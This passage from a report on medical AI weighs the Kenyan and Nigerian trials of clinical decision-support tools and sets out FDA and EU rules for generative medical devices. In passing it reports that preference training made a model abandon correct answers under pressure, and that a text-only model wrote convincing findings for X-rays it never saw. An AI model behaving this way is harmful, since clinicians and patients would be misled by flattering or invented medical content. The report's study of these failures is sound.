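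The physicians may have favored fuller notes, which is a more serious problem. They saw only what the officers had written, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who examined two patients equally well but wrote more about one could get a better grade for that visit. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, where errors fell most. It is a less convincing explanation for the drop in inappropriate medicines.

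The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and chance could explain both differences. Penda then appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for the officers without the tool. (The software recorded alerts for those officers too, but did not display them.)

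All these results are process measures, which describe what clinicians did or wrote. Korom and colleagues also measured a patient outcome. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

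OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who graded the notes, and employed several of the paper's authors.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after that rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. The Gates Foundation paid for the study.

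The researchers assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from an alert would probably apply it to later patients, whichever group they were in. Trials that assign whole groups of patients together are called cluster-randomized.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the patients nor the assistants knew which officers had the tool.

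| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Before adjustment, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer of them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial did not establish any difference.

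### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages pool all the patients, but the adjusted ratio takes account of where each patient went and which officer they saw. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
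| Clinic B, where failures are rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients in the AI group went to clinic A. If the researchers had assigned individual patients within each clinic, the groups would almost certainly have been more even. With only 103 officers to assign, chance can leave one clinic with mostly AI-assisted consultations and another with very few.

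In the Kenyan trial, the share of patients seen by an officer with the tool differed widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

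Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that, in simplified form, is:

log odds of failure = a + b × (1 if the officer has the tool, 0 if not) + clinic effect + officer effect

The clinic and officer effects let underlying failure rates differ between clinics and between officers. The adjusted odds ratio, eᵇ, compares the two groups after allowing for those differences. The officer effect also stops one busy officer with an unusually high failure rate from dominating the result.

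The model also affects the width of the confidence interval. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information about the tool than 90 patients who each see a different one. The researchers planning the trial assumed that 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because the groups were so uneven across clinics. However, it depends on the model being roughly right, and the effects of 16 clinics and 103 officers had to be estimated from only 196 failures. Another analysis estimated the tool's effect separately at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement across clinics is weaker support than it sounds.

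News coverage could give readers quite different impressions of the result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but didn't mention that the AI group had more failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, but not the adjusted ratio.

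### Better ratings and partly followed advice

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's consultations, and they gave clearly higher ratings to notes by officers who had the tool. The adjusted odds ratios for a higher rating were 1.74 for diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. For example, if 60% of diagnoses reached a given rating without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 72% reached it with the tool.

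The improvement did not appear in the specific decisions the researchers had chosen to track. Officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or identify malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient to run, not counting the cost of building and maintaining it.

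The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so they followed it in part in at least 289 of the unjustified cases. The panel evidently thought officers should often have done more.

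### Is the benefit small, or was the trial too small?

One reading of the trial is that AI Consult does little or nothing for patients' short-term outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement.

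Notes may also improve more than care does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

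The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the feedback helped them provide better care 95% of the time. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The feedback did not significantly increase the number of cases the workers detected of any of these conditions.

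For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also graded the plans from the written records. They found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans, by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the patients found a difference of only 4 points in the same direction, which could easily be chance. Neither a language model nor a reviewer working from the notes can detect a symptom that the health worker failed to record, and the Kenyan panels had the same limitation.

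The Nigerian study does not settle the question for Kenya. The 59 cases are not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose ones where the physicians thought the original plan especially harmful or the revision especially important. Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have been right to expect more benefit from treating it. The revised plans also never affected anyone's treatment, so the study did not measure patient outcomes.

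The other reading is that the tool helps, but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic for a tool whose advice officers were free to ignore. On the same assumptions, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients, and proportionally more officers.

Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer still, would need more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, put the figure at about 139,000, according to Michigan Public. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

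The comparison may also have understated what the tool can do. Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers, so many in the control group had probably used AI Consult before the trial, some until a few days earlier. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid the problems it flagged. Control-group officers who kept those habits would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, although the earlier study found a clear reduction in treatment errors only after Penda started coaching its officers.

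Fourteen days may be too short as well. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom a Penda clinical officer took to have a cold. AI Consult advised checking his heart because his heart rate was high. The officer heard a murmur, and a specialist diagnosed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would probably have gone home and recovered from his cold, and he might well have been counted as a success at 14 days. The trial's main outcome could therefore miss an important benefit, though one case can't show how often this happens.

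The evidence so far fits a small benefit better than a large one, and there may be no benefit at all. A larger trial or a better choice of outcome could narrow the range of plausible effects. Deaths matter most but are too rare in primary care to be a practical measure, and ratings of notes, though easy to collect, may not reflect patients' health. Researchers could instead follow higher-risk patients, such as people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and measure their blood pressure several months later.

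### Why no safety signal is not proof of safety

The trial's reviewers concluded that AI Consult had not caused any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion section warns against treating the lack of an observed difference as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

The trial did not prove a change in outcomes, mainly because there were few deaths or admissions, with 14 in one group and 17 in the other. The adjusted odds ratio for these events was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds by 70% or nearly doubled them. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group, and a few deaths or admissions among them could change the result.

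Finding no harm in a trial also doesn't rule out a small risk. If the tool seriously harmed a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no such case among n patients would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm around 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, and there would be a 5% chance that a trial of this size included no such case.

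Unlike the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial, the researchers in Kenya had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance. AI Consult would have met the Swedish limit of 1.20 for treatment failures, where the upper end of the range was 1.08, but not for deaths and admissions. But applying a margin chosen after the results are known is not a fair test, and a 20% increase in deaths might be unacceptable anyway.

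Harm from a missing alert is as hard to trace as harm from an omission in a drafted radiology report. The panel could not have detected it by reviewing 1,000 red alerts. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of visits where AI Consult's final treatment signal was green.

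## What the FDA reviews and the evidence it proposed to ask for in 2026

If AI Consult and a model that drafts X-ray reports both went on sale in the United States, the FDA might review only the second. AI Consult reads notes and advises a clinician, and US law exempts some software that does this from review. Software that analyses the X-ray itself cannot qualify.

### Which software counts as a device

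The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI counts as a medical device under federal law if its intended use is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA does not usually regulate software for scheduling or billing. In 2016 Congress also exempted some clinical decision support, provided that it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
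2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A medical LVLM that interprets scans fails the first criterion. The third excludes tools that advise patients directly. The fourth is hard for any language model to meet, because the explanation it writes may not be the real basis for its answer. For example, the text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained wrote convincing accounts of findings in X-rays it had never received.

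The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. It had previously held that a tool failed the third criterion if it gave one recommendation instead of a set of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, the FDA might not enforce the rules against a program that suggests a single diagnosis from a radiologist's typed findings, but a program that suggested the same diagnosis from the scan itself would still be subject to enforcement.

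### Clearance by similarity, and the route for new kinds of device

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker does not usually have to show that patients do better with the new product.

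The 510(k) comparison with a predicate device works reasonably well for a program that flags one disease, because a reviewer can compare the two devices' sensitivity and specificity. A petition asked the FDA to exempt radiology detection and triage software from the 510(k) requirement, and the American College of Radiology (2026) commented on it in February 2026.

A drafting model is much harder to match with a predicate. Even if every finding it can mention had a cleared counterpart, those counterparts would not cover which findings the model omits, how it describes the severity of those it reports, or whether it places them on the correct side of the body. Users may also ask the model for things the predicate cannot do, so even "the same intended use" is hard to establish.

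If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category of device and sets special controls, which are conditions that every later product in the category must also meet. For example, the FDA's order for pregnancy image-analysis software, reproduced in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI*, requires a detailed technical description of the algorithms and their limitations, and labelling that explains what the predicted date means. A device authorised this way can then serve as a predicate. If the first report-drafting model took this route, later competitors in its category would have to meet the same special controls.

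### Has the FDA cleared a generative device?

Sources disagree on whether regulated medical devices already use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (K253281). But in September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

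The Innolitics account deserves more weight because it is more specific and cites the FDA's summary of the clearance. Both statements could be true if UpDoc had not begun selling the product, or if the journalist did not count it as generative. As Innolitics describes it, the cleared product uses a language model to talk to the patient but not to decide the treatment. It follows a fixed protocol, and clinicians supervise it.

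UpDoc therefore gives little indication of how the FDA would judge a model that generates medical content. Developers of report-drafting models cannot use it as evidence that open-ended image interpretation fits the 510(k) pathway.

### A discussion paper without thresholds

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no thresholds, such as a required sensitivity, error rate or number of patients. The FDA's web page for the paper says it does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in future applications, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

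The agency's paper suggests judging a product's risk first, then testing it roughly as doctors are tested, with examinations followed by supervised practice. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the paper's summary of two studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation.

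### Two axes of risk

The first axis is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions: giving information without directing action, giving information that directs action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

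Advice can rank as riskier than action. According to Innolitics, the paper's examples put hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high, although that advice is only information. They also put autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat at lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

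The table applies the axes to three imaging products. The placements are illustrative, not the FDA's.

| Product | What it does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Software that measures a lung nodule on CT | Gives information without directing action | Potentially severe, because a measurement that hides growth could delay a cancer diagnosis |
| A model that drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to sign | Somewhere between information and supervised action | Ranges from limited (an old rib fracture) to severe (a collapsed lung) |
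| Software that issues reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist | Acts with full autonomy | Severe, because nobody else may look at the image |

The nodule software appears low-risk on the first axis, but Crowell & Moring report that the FDA may rate the consequences of measurement functions higher because users often cannot check the basis of the number. The drafting model is the hardest to place. Its maker could classify the draft as information, but Crowell & Moring list assigning a diagnosis as an example of taking action, and a draft that names pneumonia comes close to assigning one.

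A maker cannot use labelling to settle how far its product directs action. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper treats this as a matter of degree. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a strong recommendation less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA would assess realistic exchanges, not only first replies.

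*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with an existing international standard for device risk, which is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. More autonomy makes harm more likely because fewer people can stop an error. But how much a supervisor reduces that risk depends on whether they notice the error, and even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often made errors when the suggestion was wrong. A "supervised" product may therefore be closer in risk to an autonomous one than its label implies.

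The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, supports the two axes but argues that companies and reviewers need objective criteria and worked examples to apply them consistently. It also worries that if a small change in description brought a much larger burden of evidence, companies would design products around the boundary instead of the risk. This concern is reasonable, because the drafting model could plausibly fall on either side of such a boundary.

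Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a larger gap in the FDA's paper, which would scale the evidence to the risk but does not say what evidence each part of the grid requires. The FDA's paper also does not connect the grid to the three legal classes of device, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), which largely determine the route to market.

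### Ten things to benchmark

The first stage of testing would be benchmarking, by which the FDA means large-scale testing outside the clinic. The paper lists ten elements, and a developer would test the ones relevant to its product's intended use and risk. The table follows the list published by Innolitics. The table's last column is this report's judgement of whether a higher average score on medical image questions, the usual evidence for preference training, would be evidence on each element.

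| Element | What testers would examine | Does a higher score bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | How quickly the product raises an alarm, and whether it raises too many | No |
| Staying within its scope | Manipulative prompts and gradual drift, but also refusing too much | No |
| Calibration and deferral | Confidence on disputed or outdated information | No |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, contraindications and special populations | Yes, in part |
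| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, missing diagnoses, settling on an answer too soon | Very little |
| Quantities and measurements | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | Only if the questions test them |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | No |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs and long conversations | No |
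| Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy | Only with separate results for each group |
| Acting as an agent | Planning, noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval | No |

A higher score clearly supports only one element, clinical knowledge and task fidelity. Even that support is limited, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced most of the accuracy gain in Kim and colleagues' tests. Their small expert review is more relevant to this element because it graded the severity of errors.

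Preference training can also change the other elements, for better or worse, without the average score showing it. In tests by Blank and colleagues, DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. A developer that submitted only question-answering accuracy would leave that out. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, since a model can answer more questions correctly and remain just as overconfident about the rest.

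The list's ten elements also omit visual grounding, which matters a great deal for imaging. A developer could test it as part of task fidelity, but the list doesn't require a text-only baseline or a swapped image. The list does include robustness to rewording, but Sadanandan and Behzadan found that training for it can make answers less dependent on the image. A reviewer who followed the list closely might therefore record progress when a model had become more robust to rewording but relied less on the image.

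According to Innolitics, the paper warns that models may have seen public benchmark questions in training, that scores may already be close to the maximum, and that the cases may not represent real patients. A private test set of new cases would address these problems, but it would not remove the clues in the questions that let a text-only model do well on ReXVQA.

### Who marks the answers

The paper's benchmarking principles would rule out some common research practices. Developers would have to set their methods and pass marks in advance. The people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company applying for authorisation and the company that built the underlying model. The study of AI Consult's second version would not meet the independence requirement, because OpenAI chose the graders.

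A language model could also be the judge, under the same rules of independence. Innolitics welcomes this because it makes large tests affordable. In its example, people would grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and developers would use those grades to prepare a model to grade the rest.

That could work well for common errors. But if one report in 500 contains a dangerous error, the 1,000 human-graded reports would include only about two. Two examples are too few to show how reliably the judge detects such errors in the other 9,000 reports. Developers would need to add extra reports with dangerous errors and check the judge on those separately.

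### Testing the product, not the foundation model

The paper proposes that developers test the final product as users will receive it, not just the foundation model. The product includes the developer's instructions to the model, the way the software resizes images, any documents it looks up, its safety filters and the screen where the clinician reads the answer.

These details can matter more than the training method. In McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, reordering the answer options quadrupled MedGemma's sensitivity to pneumonia. If a company reported the foundation model's published score but sold a product that used the less favourable prompt, its evidence would apply to a different and much safer product.

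A preference-training paper is therefore a weak basis for an application, even if its results are sound. Kim and colleagues tested research models with prompts they chose themselves. A company that built on one of those models would have to repeat the tests on the finished product, and again at the hospital if the hospital's hardware could change the output.

The Chamber of Commerce objects to calling any of this a test of "competency" because the word suggests a general ability like a person's. It wants developers to test defined clinical tasks and report where a product works and where it does not. The evidence on benchmarks supports this objection. Examiners can take many abilities for granted in people that they cannot safely assume in software. For example, a doctor who passes an exam on X-rays can presumably see, but a high score on ReXVQA does not establish that a model can.

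### Five ways to confirm performance on patients

Benchmarks may not show how a product performs in real care, so the paper adds a second stage called clinical confirmation. It lists five methods for this stage, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column shows what each method would contribute for a model that drafts X-ray reports.

| Method | What happens | Use for a drafting model |
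|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product runs on inputs from past patients, with synthetic cases added where data are scarce | Measures errors in drafts cheaply, including on rare findings |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on current patients, but their carers do not see the output | Tests live images and the hospital's systems |
| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Little, unless the product talks to patients |
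| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source | Grades the severity of errors and can reveal errors in the original report |
| Prospective study | The product runs in care under a plan fixed in advance, sometimes in a randomized trial | Shows how radiologists and patients fare when drafts are in use |

The FDA suggests that a prospective study might not always be necessary. That seems reasonable for a tool that measures nodules if the radiologist can repeat the measurement. It is less convincing for a drafting model, because the first four methods do not have to include a radiologist who edits and signs the draft. They can count the omissions in a draft, but not how many the radiologist would also miss. A reader study could test this before patients are exposed, although it is not listed separately among the five methods.

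The ImageChecker is another reason for caution. It showed an advantage in the manufacturer's clinical studies, which went beyond benchmark testing, but that advantage did not carry over to routine screening.

### What counts as good enough

An open-ended report has no single correct wording, so a study also needs a standard of comparison. The paper suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. The two standards could lead to opposite decisions about the same product.

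In the Flamingo-CXR evaluation, nearly four in ten of the clinicians' reports had a clinically significant error, so clinicians would often fail a standard that allowed none. But a product held to the typical clinician's error rate could pass with just as many errors. A regulator might reasonably use that rate as the overall standard and set a stricter one for a few dangerous findings.

Another question in the paper is how large the studies should be. The answer depends mainly on how rare the errors are. In Aidoc's result for CT, for example, the rates of significant discrepancies were 2.4% with drafts and 4.4% without. A randomized comparison to confirm that result would need about 1,300 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

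Testing a rare finding takes far more X-rays. If one X-ray in 1,000 shows the finding, a company would have to collect about 50,000 consecutive X-rays to get 50 cases. A model that detected 45 of the 50 would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Companies can collect rare findings faster from past cases, then measure false alarms on an ordinary mix of patients. For a product that mentions more than 100 findings, they will still have to choose which ones justify this effort.

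Lenz raises a more basic problem, which is that the paper does not explain how to write a specification for software whose output varies. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, in which device makers already specify what a product must do and then test whether it does. Without a specification, they have no basis for setting a pass mark.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

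The most contested idea in the paper is an exchange. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of monitoring:

- The maker repeats the benchmark at intervals and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
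- Software watches for declines in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal unanticipated failures. The FDA made part of this argument in a 2025 request for comments. According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a product behaves in changing conditions.

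Innolitics sells the engineering work that monitoring would require, so it has a financial interest in whether monitoring is adopted. Its argument is stronger for adding monitoring than for reducing the tests before sale, because with fewer tests, patients treated in the first months could be exposed to problems that those tests would have found.

Monitoring can also be slow, even when it works as planned. Suppose a hospital signs 20,000 X-ray reports a year and has independent radiologists reread 200 of them. In Aidoc's study, 3.3% of the X-ray reports written with drafts had significant discrepancies. If that rate doubled after an update, the radiologists would expect to find about 13 such reports in the year instead of 7. An alarm set at 12 would have about a two-in-three chance of going off that year, compared with 1 in 25 in a year when the rate hadn't changed. Over the year, about 660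 more patients would have received a report with a significant discrepancy.

Rereading 1,000 reports would make the change easy to detect, since the reviewers would expect 66 discrepancies instead of 33. A manufacturer could also combine results from many hospitals, but the average might then hide a fault at one of them. The second readings must be independent of the draft, or they will have the same weakness as the ACR's registry.

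The FDA may be reluctant to make the exchange. Lenz points out that earlier guidance already let makers use data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but that the agency has seldom accepted this. Current quality rules require new verification when a maker changes a design, but they do not clearly cover a product whose performance drifts without a deliberate change. Monitoring for such drift may therefore need new rules or legal powers.

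### When the underlying model changes

The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates to an underlying model that another company controls. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require notice before a change, while a technical control could keep the product on one version until the maker has tested the next. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

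Makers can already agree on some changes with the FDA in advance by submitting a Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) with the original application. The plan describes how the maker intends to modify the product after sale, and changes that follow it do not need a new application. This suits a maker that plans to retrain its own model every year, but is much less suited to changes that the maker neither planned nor controls.

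After changing the product, the maker could repeat the original benchmarks. The benchmarks have to cover everything the product does, because an update could improve captions but worsen reports, as three DPO methods did with LLaVA-Med.

Tests also need to include the cases clinicians find hardest. A test that included only cancers found by screening would have shown a clear gain for the newer version of the Swedish trial's mammography program, even though it did hardly any better than the older version on interval cancers.

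The FDA also proposes a voluntary master file for foundation models. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from, how the model fails on medical tasks and how much notice the developer will give of updates. Device makers with permission could refer to the file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

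### What companies, clinicians and patients asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups focused on who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their products, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for risk-based oversight.

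The providers' position is persuasive for faults that exist before a hospital installs the product. Radiologists cannot examine the training data, and asking them to catch every error would put the burden on the people a fluent draft is most likely to mislead. But the maker cannot foresee every hospital's scanners and mix of patients. In comments on the FDA's 2025 request, the American College of Radiology stressed local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, which hospitals would have to help carry out.

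Companies mostly want the FDA to work within its existing powers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered those powers sufficient, while the radiologists' college thought the routes to market needed updating. The Chamber of Commerce accepts that a product's position on the risk grid should influence how much evidence a company must supply, but says it should not automatically decide the product's legal class or route to market.

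Companies and clinicians therefore disagree more about who pays for testing and what happens when the tests are incomplete than about whether to test. The Chamber asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough to support a review. Such examples would help companies plan, but those for drafting models should also cover how the company must test the radiologist's response, which shadow deployment leaves out.

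The 2025 consultation drew more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients mainly called for stronger reporting of problems after sale, medical groups said that manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. If companies were allowed lighter testing before sale and also avoided new duties afterwards, patients would face more uncertainty and get nothing in return. The proposed exchange of lighter testing for later monitoring is defensible only if the monitoring is compulsory and the FDA can act quickly on the results.

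Formal rules may take years. According to Covington, the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and it accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. Several report-drafting products already have Breakthrough designations, so the FDA may have to decide what evidence is enough for one of them before it has written guidance for the rest.

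## European and British requirements for medical AI

A company that wanted to sell a model for drafting chest X-ray reports in the European Union would apply to a notified body, a private assessor that a national authority has designated to certify devices. No EU agency clears medical devices as the FDA does. The notified body would assess the model under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) and, from August 2028, the AI Act. Great Britain has older device rules and plans to revise them for AI.

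### The risk class of a drafting model

The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, the class of software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment depends on the harm that a decision based on that information could cause.

| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
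| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

A drafting model would therefore be at least Class IIa. If several parts of a rule cover one device, the strictest one applies. On a literal reading, a product that reports both old rib fractures and collapsed lungs would be Class III, because missing a collapsed lung can be fatal.

MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national authorities, is more lenient because it also considers how much the clinical decision depends on the software's information. For a critically ill patient, software that makes the diagnosis is Class III, software that drives the next clinical step is Class IIb, and software that only informs the clinician is Class IIa. Class IIb seems most likely for software whose drafts a radiologist must check, but a notified body could reasonably argue for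 Class III if the drafts name diagnoses and radiologists accept most of them.

The MDR normally requires Class III devices to undergo a clinical investigation, which is a study on people. The maker of a Class IIb product can try to justify relying on other clinical data, such as results on past X-rays. The classification could therefore decide whether anyone studies radiologists using the drafts before the product goes on sale.

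### What the notified body checks

A notified body must assess any device in Class IIa or above. For a drafting model, it would audit how the company designs and tests its software, then examine the technical file, including the clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate lasting up to five years, and the company can put the CE mark on its product. It then audits the company at least once a year.

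Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the maker has to justify its own product's benefits and risks. This suits a new kind of software better than the US 510(k) route, which requires the maker to find a similar device already on sale. But the maker chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its product, so the system depends on national authorities supervising these bodies well. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for Class III and implantable devices, but not for Class IIb software, so a radiologist may have to ask the company for its data.

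### Three parts of clinical evidence

Another guidance document, MDCG 2020-1, divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. The table applies them to a draft that reports consolidation.

| Part | What the maker must show | Evidence for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to a real clinical condition | Textbooks and studies linking consolidation to pneumonia and other diseases |
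| Technical performance | The software produces the intended output accurately and reliably from its input | Tests on reference X-rays from different machines, including repeated runs |
| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant for the intended patients and users | Sensitivity, specificity and severe errors on typical patients, and the reports that radiologists sign after reading the drafts |

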